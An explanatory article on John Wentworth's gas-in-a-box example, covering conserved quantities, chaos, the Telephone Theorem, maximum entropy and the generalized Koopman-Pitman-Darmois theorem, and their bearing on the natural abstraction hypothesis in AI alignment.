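# John Wentworth's gas-in-a-box example: conserved quantities, maximum entropy and natural abstractions

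## The box of gas and the hypothesis it illustrates

John Wentworth is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that do what people want. Since 2019 he has worked on a theory of abstraction, which aims to explain why a mind can get by with a few coarse concepts, such as "tree" or "temperature", in a world of vastly many particles. He often uses a box of gas as an example. Although the gas contains an enormous number of atoms, an observer needs only a handful of measurements to predict nearly everything that can be predicted about its distant future. Wentworth argues that much of the everyday world resembles the gas in this respect, and that humans and AI systems may therefore arrive at similar concepts.

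### One mole of argon

A rigid, sealed and insulated cube, 1 metre on each side, holds 1 mole of argon (about 6 × 10²³ atoms) at about 300 K (27 °C). The microstate of the gas is the exact position and velocity of every atom. In classical mechanics, each atom's position takes three numbers and its velocity takes three more, so the microstate takes about 3.6 × 10²⁴ numbers. Nobody could measure all of them, and an engineer doesn't need them to find the force on the walls. Once the gas has reached equilibrium, its energy, volume and particle count are enough to calculate it. These three large-scale numbers are the gas's state variables.

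Two formulas connect the quantities. Write N for the number of atoms, V for the volume, T for the absolute temperature, P for the pressure and k for Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Argon atoms travel singly and hardly attract one another at this density, so the gas is very nearly ideal and its energy U is all energy of motion:

U = (3/2)NkT  and  PV = NkT

For one mole, Nk is about 8.31 joules per kelvin. The energy is 1.5 × 8.31 × 300, or about 3,700 joules. The pressure in a volume of 1 cubic metre is 8.31 × 300, or about 2,500 pascals, roughly a fortieth of atmospheric pressure.

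The choice of variables is partly a matter of convenience. The same formulas give the temperature, T = 2U/(3Nk), and the pressure, P = 2U/(3V), from U, V and N. They also give the particle count, N = PV/(kT), and the energy, U = (3/2)PV, from P, V and T. Each set determines the other, so two observers can track different variables and still have the same information about the gas.

The atoms constantly exchange energy as they collide, but their total energy stays at 3,700 joules as long as no heat crosses the walls. Unlike the position of one atom, the total energy is a conserved quantity, meaning that the system's own motion doesn't change it. The sealed, rigid walls also keep the number of atoms and the volume constant.

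In statistics, a sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps all the information relevant to some target. Wentworth gives a textbook example in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview from May 2022. If one quantity is measured many times with normally distributed noise, the mean and standard deviation of the measurements contain all the information the measurements provide about it, whether there are ten or ten million. In the argon box, the data are the present microstate, the target is the state of the gas far in the future, and the energy, volume and particle count together form the sufficient statistic.

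Someone who has only this summary still doesn't know nearly all the detail of the gas. Entropy measures this kind of uncertainty for any probability distribution. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has about 0.08 bits. For an observer who knows only the argon's three state variables, an immense number of microstates remain possible, so the entropy is immense too. The observer still knows the pressure almost exactly, despite knowing almost nothing about the atoms.

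### Information that matters far away

In *What is Abstraction?*, from December 2019, Wentworth described abstraction as discarding information from a detailed model while still being able to answer certain questions, which he called queries. For a gas, the detailed model covers all the molecules and the forces between them, and the queries concern large-scale measurements. One of his sample queries is whether a gas has a pressure of 12 torr, a volume of 1 cubic metre and a temperature of 110 K. The argon box has that volume, but its pressure is about 19 torr and its temperature is 300 K, so the answer is no, and one can determine this without knowing any of the 3.6 × 10²⁴ coordinates.

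Wentworth immediately noticed a problem with this definition. If the maker of a map may choose the queries, any map is an abstraction of any territory, because the maker can pick questions that the map happens to answer. A commenter on the post raised a related worry, using the contrived example of whether a certain hash of a DNA sequence (a number computed by scrambling the sequence) is prime. Hardly anyone would want that concept, but an agent whose goal was to produce such DNA would find it very useful. Wentworth replied that some compressed information serves a far wider range of goals than the rest. For example, DNA written as a string of four letters is useful for far more purposes than the hash. On this view, an abstraction is natural when a large set of queries all require roughly the same information. He took his examples from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives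 the bulk behaviour of matter from its particles.

By March 2020 Wentworth had a general rule for which queries count. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* he proposed that abstraction keeps the information relevant to things "far away" and throws out everything else. Let X stand for all the variables in some chunk of the world and f(X) for a summary of them. The summary is adequate if, for every variable Y that is far from X,

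P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

In words, someone who knows only the summary predicts Y as well as someone who knows every detail.

Distance here can mean time, space or a number of causal steps. The argon a day from now is far from the argon at this moment. In an example from Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), a thermometer is far from a toaster because many layers of air molecules lie between them. The general version, given in the AXRP interview, uses a series of nested boundaries around something in a diagram of causes and effects, where whatever lies inside a boundary can affect the outside only through it. Things beyond many such boundaries are far away. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that one can pack the boundaries closely or loosely, so counting them doesn't measure distance. Wentworth agreed that the construction only defines a limit.

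The natural abstraction hypothesis extends this idea from gases to the world in general. *Natural Abstraction*, a topic page on LessWrong, the online forum where Wentworth publishes, reproduces his April 2021 statement of it. Wentworth first claims that "our physical world abstracts well", meaning that for most systems, the information relevant far away has many fewer dimensions than the system itself. He then claims that these small summaries are the objects and concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn to use approximately the same ones.

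*Natural Abstractions*, a critique from March 2023, splits the hypothesis in two. The universality hypothesis holds that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis holds that functions of redundant or conserved information are a good mathematical description of those abstractions. Either could be true without the other. Minds might converge because they learn from similar data, even if the mathematics of conserved information describes their abstractions poorly. The world might also contain conserved summaries that many minds ignore.

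Wentworth treats how far the argon example generalises as an empirical question. In the slides for a May 2021 Topos Institute talk, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, he says that the summary turns out empirically to be low-dimensional, and that something like this must often hold for science to work as it does. His favourite example beyond the gas is a solid object. In the AXRP interview, he told Filan that about six numbers summarise the position of a water bottle, although it contains a mole of particles. Filan pointed out that one also needs to know whether the lid is open, which adds a few more numbers, but the total is still tiny next to 10²⁴.

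### Finding human concepts inside an AI's model

The hypothesis matters to alignment because of a problem with giving AIs goals. An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to model the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems* (2011) explains that a programmer can write an agent's goal as a utility function, which gives each possible state a numerical score, and that those states belong to the agent's own ontology. That ontology may not contain the things the programmer had in mind. Ontology identification is the problem of finding whatever in an AI's model of the world corresponds to the things humans refer to and care about.

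Suppose someone asks an AI to keep the argon at 300 K, and the AI models the box as 3.6 × 10²⁴ coordinates with no variable for temperature. The request can be translated into those coordinates because temperature is the average kinetic energy per atom multiplied by 2/(3k), but nobody can write down the corresponding formula for a tree.

People value things like trees. Wentworth told AXRP, "I care about my pants and windows and trees and stuff", and not so much about fluctuations in quantum fields. He concluded that the inputs to a person's utility function are variables in that person's model of the world, not the quantum fields themselves, since the world consisted of quantum fields long before any human model included them. An AI's model has its own variables, which need not correspond to anything in particular. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, however, there is reason to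 expect some of them to match things in the world that humans also represent. Researchers could then hope to find those variables inside a neural network. They could also search for human values among functions of macroscopic things, a far smaller set than all possible functions of quantum fields.

If the hypothesis is false, an AI might predict the world very well using concepts none of which corresponds to "window". The argon box appeals to Wentworth because there a translation between the AI's concepts and human ones can be shown to exist.

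### The example across Wentworth's texts

Wentworth has used the gas example for different purposes over time. In *What is Abstraction?* and the more polished *Public Static* of June 2020, it only illustrates what the word "abstraction" means. In the latter, one can keep the average energy and the number of particles, discard all information about the individual particles, and still predict the pressure precisely. Neither use of the example explains why such a short summary should be enough.

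*Chaos Induces Abstractions*, which LessWrong's *Abstraction* topic page dates to 18 March 2021, offers an explanation. It models gas molecules as frictionless billiard balls. Their motion is chaotic, meaning that small errors grow exponentially, and this ruins every long-range prediction except those based on energy, volume and the number of molecules. By September 2021 Wentworth had published *The Telephone Theorem*, which proposes a general result about information passing through a long chain of steps and applies it to the gas, with snapshots of the molecules at successive moments as the steps.

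Wentworth makes a small error in that post when he calls temperature, density and pressure equivalent to energy, molecule count and volume. In an ideal gas, density and temperature already determine the pressure, P = (N/V)kT, so pressure adds no information and the three numbers can't determine the size of the box. For example, a box with twice the volume of the argon box, holding 2 moles at 300 K, has the same temperature, density and pressure but contains about 7,500 joules instead of 3,700. Replacing either density or pressure with volume corrects the list and doesn't affect the argument about conserved quantities.

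*Maxent and Abstractions*, from May 2022, often appears alongside these texts. In it, Wentworth argues that, given the high-level summary of a system, the low-level details should follow a maximum-entropy distribution, the most uncertain distribution that satisfies the stated constraints. He points to statistical mechanics as a field where distributions of that form already occur, but he never describes a box of gas.

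In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about everything they can observe but explain the observations with different hidden variables. They ask when one agent can guarantee that its hidden variables are a function of the other's. A gas is a simple example of the structure they need. According to *Trying to understand John Wentworth’s research agenda*, two chunks of gas that are not too close together have approximately independent low-level states given their temperature.

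In *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, Wentworth calls gases the "most canonical example" of a natural ontology. He argues that even a superintelligence has instruments of limited precision, so it would track the gas's conserved quantities, adopt the maximum-entropy distribution that fits them, and make the same predictions as a human scientist.

### Three questions in one example

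That last argument starts with the motion of atoms and ends, a few sentences later, with the concepts of a superintelligence. It includes answers to three different questions.

The dynamics of the gas explain why energy, volume and particle count keep their predictive value while nearly everything else about the microstate loses it. The explanation would be the same if nobody were observing the gas.

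Those three numbers alone do not determine what an observer should believe about the atoms. Argon in a one-cubic-metre box could have an energy of 3,700 joules whether it was spread evenly or crowded into one corner, so the observer needs some principle for deciding how likely each possibility is.

Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, suggested to Wentworth that pressure may be a useful abstraction only because people care about macroscopic patterns, and that it would be no use to someone who cared about the position of one exact particle. Wentworth answered that pressure would still be natural for such a person if the task were to predict the particle's later position from earlier data on the same gas, because the usual high-level variables summarise, to a very good approximation, the information that the earlier state gives about the later one. His answer assumes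 that the two times are not too close together. Over the few nanoseconds before an argon atom next hits a neighbour, its present position and velocity predict where it will be far better than the pressure does.

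## Why only conserved quantities stay predictable

An atom's position and velocity lose their predictive value once the atom starts hitting its neighbours. Wentworth explains this with frictionless billiard balls, where one can work out by hand how fast an error grows.

### Errors that multiply at every collision

Suppose identical balls of radius R stand in a straight line with their centres a distance L apart. A player tries to send the first ball along the line but gets the direction wrong by a small angle Δθ. When the ball reaches the second one, it is off to the side by about LΔθ. The second ball leaves along the line joining the two centres at the moment of contact. Those centres are 2R apart, so the offset tilts that line by about LΔθ/2R. The second ball's angular error is therefore L/2R times the first ball's, and the third ball's is larger again by the same factor. After n collisions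 the error is about

(L/2R)ⁿ Δθ

With balls 6 cm across and 30 cm apart, the error grows fivefold at each collision. In the argon box it grows far faster, because an atom is about 0.34 nanometres across and travels about 3.2 micrometres between collisions (the mean free path), which makes L/2R roughly 9,500. At an average speed of 400 metres per second, each atom collides about once every 8 nanoseconds. An observer who knew an atom's direction to 20 decimal places would lose about four places per collision and have none left after 40 nanoseconds.

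Even that is optimistic, because an atom also picks up errors from the atoms it hits. In *Largest Lyapunov Exponent for Many Particle Systems at Low Densities*, van Zon, van Beijeren and Dellago model this by giving each atom an imaginary watch that counts how many times its error has multiplied. When two atoms collide, both watches jump to the later reading and advance by one tick. In a very large gas, the watches advance about 4.3 ticks in the average time between one atom's collisions. Simulations of hard spheres agreed with the model. For the argon box, their formula gives roughly 5 × 10⁹ per second for the largest Lyapunov exponent, the fastest rate at which small errors grow exponentially.

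Exponentially growing error ruins a prediction only when it grows faster than the quantity being predicted. A commenter on Wentworth's billiard argument gave the example of 1,000 cells, counted to within 1%, that double every hour. After ten hours the error exceeds 10,000 cells, but it is still 1% of the population. But a billiard ball's direction can be wrong by at most half a turn, so an observer whose error has grown that large knows nothing about it.

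All this depends on collisions between atoms, and an ideal gas has none, as Frigg and Werndl (2011) note in *Explaining Thermodynamic-Like Behavior in Terms of Epsilon-Ergodicity*. In a cube with smooth walls, each atom would keep its speed along each of the three axes forever and only reverse direction at the walls. The gas would have about 1.8 × 10²⁴ conserved quantities, so no short summary could capture everything that stays predictable. Argon at this density is only nearly ideal because its atoms do collide, and Wentworth's argument applies to this dilute gas of colliding spheres.

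Chaos doesn't guarantee a short list of conserved quantities either. In *Kinetic Theory Estimates for the Kolmogorov-Sinai Entropy, and the Largest Lyapunov Exponents*, van Beijeren, van Zon and Dorfman show by approximate calculation that a dilute hard-sphere gas is chaotic. They add that their method can't determine whether the gas's microstates form a single region or several regions that the gas can't move between. If there were several, the gas would stay in the region it started in, and the identity of that region would be another conserved quantity.

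The evidence against such extra records comes from work on ergodicity. A system is ergodic if, over a long enough time, the share of time it spends in each region of its possible microstates equals that region's share of the total volume. Frigg and Werndl report proofs of this for spheres in a space without walls, where a sphere that leaves on one side re-enters on the other. The proofs cover almost all combinations of masses and radii, but in 2011 nobody knew whether they covered equal masses, the case that matters for argon. Total momentum is also conserved in that space, but not in a box with walls. For many spheres in a box, the evidence comes from simulations. With more realistic, smoothly varying forces between atoms, a small fraction of microstates may behave differently.

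### Where the lost information goes

The atoms' motion is deterministic and reversible, so their collisions destroy no information. Someone who knew the microstate exactly could calculate any later or earlier one. Yet even a very precise measurement becomes useless within a microsecond.

In Wentworth's explanation, a measurement gives only the leading digits of each position and velocity. As errors grow, the leading digits at later times depend on digits further and further back in the starting values, which the observer never measured. The original measurement still restricts the later microstate, but it does so through relations between leading and trailing digits.

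He compares this to someone flipping two coins in secret and revealing only that they match. The listener gains one bit of information, but each coin on its own is still equally likely to be heads or tails. An observer of the argon similarly ends up with a huge amount of information about combinations of digits but almost none about the leading digits that determine where the atoms are.

This mixing does not change the conserved quantities, so an observer who knows the total energy to within 1% at the start will still know it to within 1% a year later.

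*Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* adds a second argument that doesn't involve motion. It considers a function with a million input bits and one output bit, where a coin flip determines the output for each possible input. If an observer knows the whole function and all but 50 of the input bits, 2⁵⁰ inputs (about 10¹⁵) remain possible. Their outputs are independent coin flips, so very nearly half of them will be 1. The observer's probability for a 1 typically differs from one half by about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which amounts to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits of information about the output. Each further unknown bit halves that information.

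Almost all functions of many inputs behave this way, so Wentworth suggests that useful concepts must come from the rare functions that don't. *$500 Bounty/Prize Problem* illustrates the two extremes with a string of random bits. If one bit is missing, the string's parity (whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s) is unknown, but the majority value can usually be determined even with 10% of the bits missing. Wentworth expects natural abstractions to resemble the majority, because different agents see different parts of the world and could not otherwise agree on them.

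A commenter on the insensitive-functions post used parity to show that a quantity can be conserved without being easy to observe. If every step in a toy world flips an even number of bits, the parity of the whole string never changes, but an observer must read every bit to know it. Wentworth's example needs a quantity that is both conserved and easy to estimate, and the energy of the argon is both. The kinetic energies of a million randomly chosen atoms, a tiny fraction of the gas, give the average to within about 0.1%.

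### The gas as a game of telephone

In the game of telephone, players whisper a message down a line, and it usually arrives garbled. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem describes what gets through a very long line. The original message is M₀, and each later message, M₁, M₂ and so on, depends only on the one before. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ is the number of bits that Mₙ reveals about M₀. It can fall but not rise from one step to the next, and it can't go below zero, so it must level off. Far down the line, each step loses almost none of the remaining information about M₀.

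Even a small error rate destroys nearly all the information if the line of players is long enough. If each player passes on a single bit with a 1% chance of error, the second player has about 0.92 bits of information about the original. After 500 steps, only about 10⁻⁹ bits remain.

The theorem then identifies what a lossless step requires. For each message that could arrive at step n, let fₙ be the probability distribution over M₀ that a listener would infer from it. Someone who has heard Mₙ learns nothing more about M₀ from Mₙ₊₁, which is only a copy of a copy. If the step has also lost nothing, someone who has heard Mₙ₊₁ learns nothing more from Mₙ. Both listeners must then infer the same distribution, so

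fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

for every pair of messages that can occur together. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint: some feature of each message always equals the matching feature of the next. Everything the message reveals about M₀ is contained in that feature. If players garble the words but always keep the length, for example, then only the length gets through.

For the argon, the messages are snapshots of the microstate at successive moments. The theorem needs some randomness between them, because in an exact classical gas each snapshot would determine the next and the entire microstate would count as preserved. Wentworth gets the randomness from quantum uncertainty, which the collisions quickly amplify. Only information about the energy, the number of atoms and the volume survives, because these stay the same from one snapshot to the next. He adds that any further constraint would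 have to be included too. In a perfectly smooth spherical container, for example, the walls can't exert a twisting force on the gas, so its total angular momentum would stay constant and an observer would also need to know how fast the gas was spinning.

The constraint may also become exact only gradually. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, then cuts two more to match each of those, and so on, discarding the old pieces each time. Each cut adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ. No string reliably matches its parent, but the average length changes less and less from one generation to the next, because the errors of more strings cancel. In the limit, the average preserves the original length as well as one measurement with error σ would, although no individual string does.

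### An atom displaced by one angstrom

The theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many steps and doesn't determine how long any particular information takes to disappear. Thomas Kwa's LessWrong question *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?* (2024) is about how long information lasts in the same box of argon. The atoms start with random positions and velocities, and someone then moves one atom by 1 angstrom (0.1 nanometres) in a random direction. A forecaster with unlimited computing power knows everything about the starting state except this displacement. Kwa asks whether the forecaster can say, with more than 51% confidence, which half of the box will contain more atoms after 20 seconds.

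The two halves will be almost exactly equal, typically differing by about 8 × 10¹¹ atoms, or roughly one atom in a trillion. Kwa thought the answer was no, since colliding balls are a textbook case of chaos and each atom would have collided millions of times. Another user, habryka, thought the forecaster could exceed 99.999%, because so many atoms should have some structure that stays predictable.

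Kwa is right about the individual atoms. An offset of 0.1 nanometres is a large fraction of an atom's width, so the displaced atom leaves its first collision in a different enough direction to miss the atom it would have hit next. The disturbance spreads at roughly the speed of the atoms and should reach the whole box within several milliseconds.

One commenter tried to answer the question using the Lyapunov exponent. From a simulation of a few hundred atoms, they estimated it at 1 or 2 per crossing of the box, which takes an atom about 1/400 of a second. At that rate, an error would grow by a factor of more than e⁸⁰⁰⁰ over 20 seconds, and an error of 1 angstrom would reach 1 metre in about a tenth of a second. The formula of van Zon and colleagues gives an exponent about ten million times larger. But someone pointed out in reply that this reasoning would also rule out sound waves lasting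 several seconds, which do exist. The commenter agreed, and added that slow vortices and the spread of one gas through another also last longer than a second.

The exponent measures how fast errors about individual atoms grow, whereas a sound wave is a pattern in the combined motion of a huge number of atoms. A collision passes momentum and energy from one atom to another without changing the totals. A pattern half a box wide disappears only when atoms carry momentum and energy across that distance, which they do in random steps of about 3 micrometres. Viscosity and heat conduction are the large-scale effects of this slow transport. Kwa first wrote that elastic collisions implied zero viscosity and later corrected himself.

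The thread's participants did not know how quickly the standing waves would fade, but one can estimate it from standard values for argon at 300 K. The viscosity η is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ pascal-seconds and the thermal conductivity κ about 0.018 watts per metre-kelvin. The density ρ in this box is 0.040 kilograms per cubic metre, and the heat capacity c is 520 joules per kilogram-kelvin at constant pressure. Heat then spreads with a diffusivity D = κ/(ρc) of about 8.5 × 10⁻⁴ square metres per second. The longest temperature pattern, warmer at one end of the box and cooler at the other, decays by a factor of e in

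1/(π²D) ≈ 120 seconds

for a box 1 metre long. The longest sound wave sloshes between the ends about 161 times a second. Viscosity and heat conduction together damp it with an effective diffusivity of ½[4η/(3ρ) + ⅔D], about 6.6 × 10⁻⁴, which gives a decay time of about 150 seconds.

Both figures are estimates and assume smooth, perfectly elastic, insulating walls. If friction with the walls slowed the gas, the sound would die out in about a second, but the temperature pattern would stay largely intact.

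Kwa doubted that any wave would start with enough energy to matter. At equilibrium each one carries only about kT, or 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. But a faint wave decays at the same rate as a loud one, and the random disturbances that could mask it are just as faint. Another commenter argued that many shorter, quickly fading waves also affect the left-right balance. Most of them don't, because a wave that varies from top to bottom adds as many atoms to each half as it removes. The longest left-right patterns account for about 81% of the variance in the difference between the halves, and they keep more than four-fifths of their amplitude after 20 seconds.

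Treating the fluctuations as damped waves driven by random noise, the forecaster could predict about 60% of that variance, enough to name the correct half nearly 80% of the time, averaged over starting states. On this estimate, the answer to Kwa's literal question is yes, since a forecaster could beat 51% from almost any starting state. A forecaster could reach Habryka's 99.999% from fewer than one starting state in a thousand.

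### Different summaries for different horizons

The state variables don't help answer Kwa's question. An observer who knew only the energy, volume and particle count would have to guess between the halves, while one who also knew the longest sound and temperature patterns would do far better. The three numbers are a sufficient statistic for the distant future, but not for 20 seconds ahead.

The best summary of the argon box changes with time. Over a few nanoseconds or so, an atom's own position and velocity matter most. After many collisions, most of the useful information is in how density, flow and temperature vary from place to place. Fine details disappear first, because a pattern's decay time is proportional to the square of its length. A temperature pattern that alternates every centimetre lasts about a hundredth of a second. By 20 seconds, fewer than a hundred numbers describe all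 the patterns that would still have a substantial part of their amplitude. After ten minutes, even the longest patterns have shrunk to about 2% or less of their starting amplitude, and almost the only useful information left is the state variables.

This still fits the spirit of Wentworth's argument. Density, flow and temperature last because they track mass, momentum and energy, which collisions can only move around. But an account that sorts information into "conserved" and "wiped out" doesn't describe this long middle period.

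*What Is a Macrostate?* (Shalizi and Moore, 2003) distinguishes three levels of large-scale description. The thermodynamic level uses totals and averages for the whole system. The hydrodynamic level uses local densities of quantities such as mass and energy. The Boltzmannian level is finer still and counts the atoms in each small range of position and velocity. Physicists have successfully tested theories at all three levels. Shalizi and Moore conclude that the levels coexist because they answer different questions, and that none is more objective than the others.

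They also propose a way to find the right variables. An observer starts with whatever they can measure and want to predict. If past measurements help predict the next one even when the present one is known, the observer adds variables until the present values are enough. For example, someone tracking the left-right balance of the argon can't tell from its value at a single moment whether the sound wave is moving atoms to the left or to the right, so they would soon have to add the flow of the gas and its temperature pattern.

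Shalizi and Moore compare levels of description by calculating what fraction of the information in a description helps to predict its own future. For a cubic centimetre of argon that exchanges heat with its surroundings, specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 help to predict the energy a millisecond later, a fraction of 0.87. Specifying the microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of them help to predict the microstate a nanosecond later. Over a millisecond, that fraction would be essentially zero.

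The same exchange of heat eventually makes an energy measurement useless for prediction too. Shalizi and Moore consider a litre of gas with a fixed temperature and number of molecules, and suppose someone measures its pressure and energy once a year. Each reading fluctuates slightly around its average, and one year's fluctuation doesn't help predict the next year's. A measurement of the argon's energy remains useful for prediction as long as the argon stays insulated.

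## What maximum entropy adds to the argument

The argon's state variables don't determine how likely each microstate is, so an observer who wants to predict anything about individual atoms needs a further rule. Under maximum-entropy reasoning, or maxent, the observer chooses the highest-entropy distribution that satisfies the known constraints, because any other choice would assume information the observer doesn't have.

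### From an average energy to a distribution

Suppose a particle can have any of the energies E₁, E₂ and so on, with unknown probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The observer knows only its average energy, Ē. Maxent means maximising the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, while the probabilities add up to 1 and the average stays at Ē. The standard method attaches a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint and finds where the combined expression

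−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − α(Σ pᵢ − 1) − β(Σ pᵢEᵢ − Ē)

stops changing as each pᵢ varies. This requires −ln pᵢ − 1 − α − βEᵢ = 0, and therefore

pᵢ = exp(−βEᵢ) / Z

where Z is the sum of all the exponentials and makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann distribution. In physics, β equals 1/(kT), so a hotter system has a smaller multiplier and spreads its probability more evenly over the energies.

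In a small case, the possible energies are 0, 1 and 2, and the average energy is 0.6. If energy 2 has probability t, the constraints give energy 0 probability 0.4 + t and energy 1 probability 0.6 − 2t, so t can range from 0 to 0.3. The entropy is 0.97 bits at t = 0 and 0.88 bits at t = 0.3. It peaks in between, at 1.41 bits, where the probabilities are about 0.554, 0.292 and 0.154. Each is about 0.527 times the one before, so β = −ln 0.527, or about 0.64.

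The same calculation for an argon atom gives each component of its velocity a normal distribution around zero. At 300 K the standard deviation is about 250 metres per second.

### Exact totals and known averages

This derivation starts from an average energy, whereas the insulated box has an exact total. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment organisation, used dice to explain why the difference hardly matters for a gas. If two dice add up to 5, neither can be a six. Someone who knew only that the average was 2.5 would use maxent to give a six a probability of about 5%. But if 2,000 dice add up to 5,000, the chance that a particular die shows a six is almost exactly the same 5%.

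The three-level particles behave in the same way. When five of them share exactly 3 units of energy, there are 30 equally likely arrangements, and a given particle has energy 0 in 16 of them, energy 1 in 10 and energy 2 in 4. With more particles, the probabilities approach the maxent values:

| Particles | Total energy | Energy 0 | Energy 1 | Energy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.533 | 0.333 | 0.133 |
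| 10 | 6 | 0.545 | 0.309 | 0.145 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.553 | 0.294 | 0.153 |
| Maxent | average of 0.6 each | 0.554 | 0.292 | 0.154 |

The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of particles, so for a mole of argon nobody could measure it.

### Choosing the constraints

The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued in 1957 that statistical mechanics is an example of this kind of inference. In his view, the Boltzmann distribution describes what someone should believe about a system when they know only its average energy.

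Maxent determines what to believe given a set of constraints, but it doesn't help choose them. An observer could use one atom's energy at noon as a constraint, and maxent would still produce a distribution, but that distribution would be badly out of date a microsecond later. Conservation and mixing are the reasons to use the total energy instead.

The right constraints also depend on how much time has passed. If someone warmed one end of the box ten seconds ago, maximizing entropy with only the total energy fixed would wrongly predict the same temperature throughout.

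According to *KPD is a weak obstruction*, a forum post that draws on Jaynes's textbook, a redundant constraint gets a multiplier of zero and so has no effect, while a missing constraint causes recognisable errors. In physics, such errors have sometimes led to new postulates, such as Planck's proposal that energy comes in discrete amounts.

The post also points out that the exponential shape comes from the choice to maximise entropy. Other measures of how far one distribution departs from another, called f-divergences, give different shapes under the same constraints. These include power laws, in which extreme values are much more common. In the post's thought experiment, a machine turns a rock containing two carbon isotopes into a sheet of graphene, whose area and mass give the share of each isotope. Models based on different f-divergences all match that share but differ in how they distribute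 the isotopes among the hexagonal cells, and only a finer measurement could distinguish between them. For dilute gases, measurements of molecular speeds support the entropy version, but nobody has comparable measurements for most everyday objects.

### Wentworth's general formula

In *Maxent and Abstractions*, Wentworth proposed that most real systems resemble the gas. Given a system's high-level variables X_H, its low-level details X_L should have the distribution

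P[X_L | X_H] = (1/Z) P[X_L] exp(λ(X_H) · Σ fᵢ)

| Symbol | General meaning | In the argon box |
|---|---|---|
| X_L | low-level state | microstate |
| X_H | high-level variables | temperature |
| fᵢ | a feature of one small part of the system | kinetic energy of atom i |
| λ(X_H) | Lagrange multipliers | −1/(kT) |
| P[X_L] | background distribution | N atoms spread evenly through the volume V, with all velocities weighted equally |
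| Z | normalising constant | makes the probabilities add up to 1 |

The multiplier is negative here because Wentworth writes the exponent without a minus sign. In the three-level case, λ would be −0.64. Each fᵢ can also depend on the variables that directly influence part i, so the formula can include forces between neighbouring atoms. The particle count and volume have no multipliers because they are already part of the background distribution.

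If the formula held generally, abstractions would be much easier to compute, because researchers would need only a few features and multipliers. Wentworth acknowledged that he had no fully satisfying argument for it but offered two partial ones.

### The argument from mixing

This argument builds on the Telephone Theorem. Let X be the argon's microstate now and Mₙ the nth of a series of later snapshots. Someone who sees only snapshot n + 1 doesn't know what snapshot n looked like, so their beliefs about X are an average over the possibilities:

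P[X | Mₙ₊₁] = Σ P[X | Mₙ] P[Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁]

Averaging distributions tends to raise entropy. Suppose one message would convince a listener that a coin had landed heads, and another that it had landed tails. If the next step makes the two messages indistinguishable, the listener goes from certainty to 1 bit of uncertainty.

Averaging can leave some features of a distribution unchanged. Averaging is linear, so Wentworth looks for features that are also linear in the probabilities, which means expected values, such as the average energy. He expects the entropy to rise until the distribution is the most uncertain one with those expected values, which is the maximum entropy form. He checked this by computer on small systems but called the argument "hand-wavy".

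The argument's weakest step is the last one, since a quantity can keep rising without ever reaching its maximum. The conclusion may also be trivial. Far enough along the chain, the whole distribution stops changing, so every expected value is conserved. With enough constraints, maxent can reproduce any distribution. For a particle whose energy can be 0, 1 or 2, the average energy and the average squared energy determine all three probabilities. The maxent form is therefore informative only when a few constraints are enough, and the argument doesn't establish that they are.

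Wentworth's main complaint was that the messages form a single line, with no layout in space, so he couldn't show that the conserved features are sums of local terms, as the energy of a gas is.

### The argument from resampling

The other argument starts with resampling, which discards the value of one randomly chosen variable and draws a new one from its distribution given all the others. This step is repeated many times. Resampling a variable destroys any information found only in that variable, but information it shares with the others can be recovered from them.

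Wentworth illustrates this with a coin flip and a written record of the result. If the record is always right, either can be recovered from the other any number of times. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, almost no information about the original flip remains after 100 such steps.

Suppose the observer doesn't know the temperature of the argon in the box. To resample one atom, they estimate the temperature from all the others and draw a new velocity from the distribution for that temperature. This erases the atom's old velocity but barely changes the temperature. Because each estimate is slightly off, the temperature does drift, but every atom would have to be redrawn about 5 × 10¹⁹ times before it had typically shifted by 1%.

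Let F(X) be whatever the procedure conserves perfectly. After a very long run from a starting state X⁰, the final state X can be any state with F(X) = F(X⁰), and these states keep their original relative probabilities. Wentworth argues that this distribution also keeps the system's original pattern of local interactions. If F is a short summary, he can then apply the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois (gKPD) theorem.

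Koopman (1936), in *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*, was one of three people who independently found the classical theorem. It concerns repeated, independent measurements of the same thing. A sufficient statistic can stay the same size as the data grow only if the data x and the unknown parameter Θ are linked through an expression of the form

exp(f(Θ) · Σ g(xᵢ))

Maximum entropy also produces this form. For normally distributed measurements, g(x) consists of x and x², so their two running totals are enough. If Θ is the temperature of the argon and the data are the atoms' velocities, g is an atom's kinetic energy and the sufficient statistic is the total kinetic energy.

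In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth extends the theorem to variables that influence one another, as long as each interacts directly with only a few others. The proof takes the ratio of the data's probabilities under two values of Θ, whose logarithm is a sum of local terms. If a summary of D numbers determines the sum for every value of Θ, then nearly all the terms must vary in the same D directions, which leads to the exponential form.

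At most D variables may be exceptions if the variables are independent given Θ, and fewer than k²D if each variable has at most k others in its immediate neighbourhood. In a circuit of simple logic gates k is 6, so with a one-number summary, fewer than 36 variables may be exceptions, however large the circuit.

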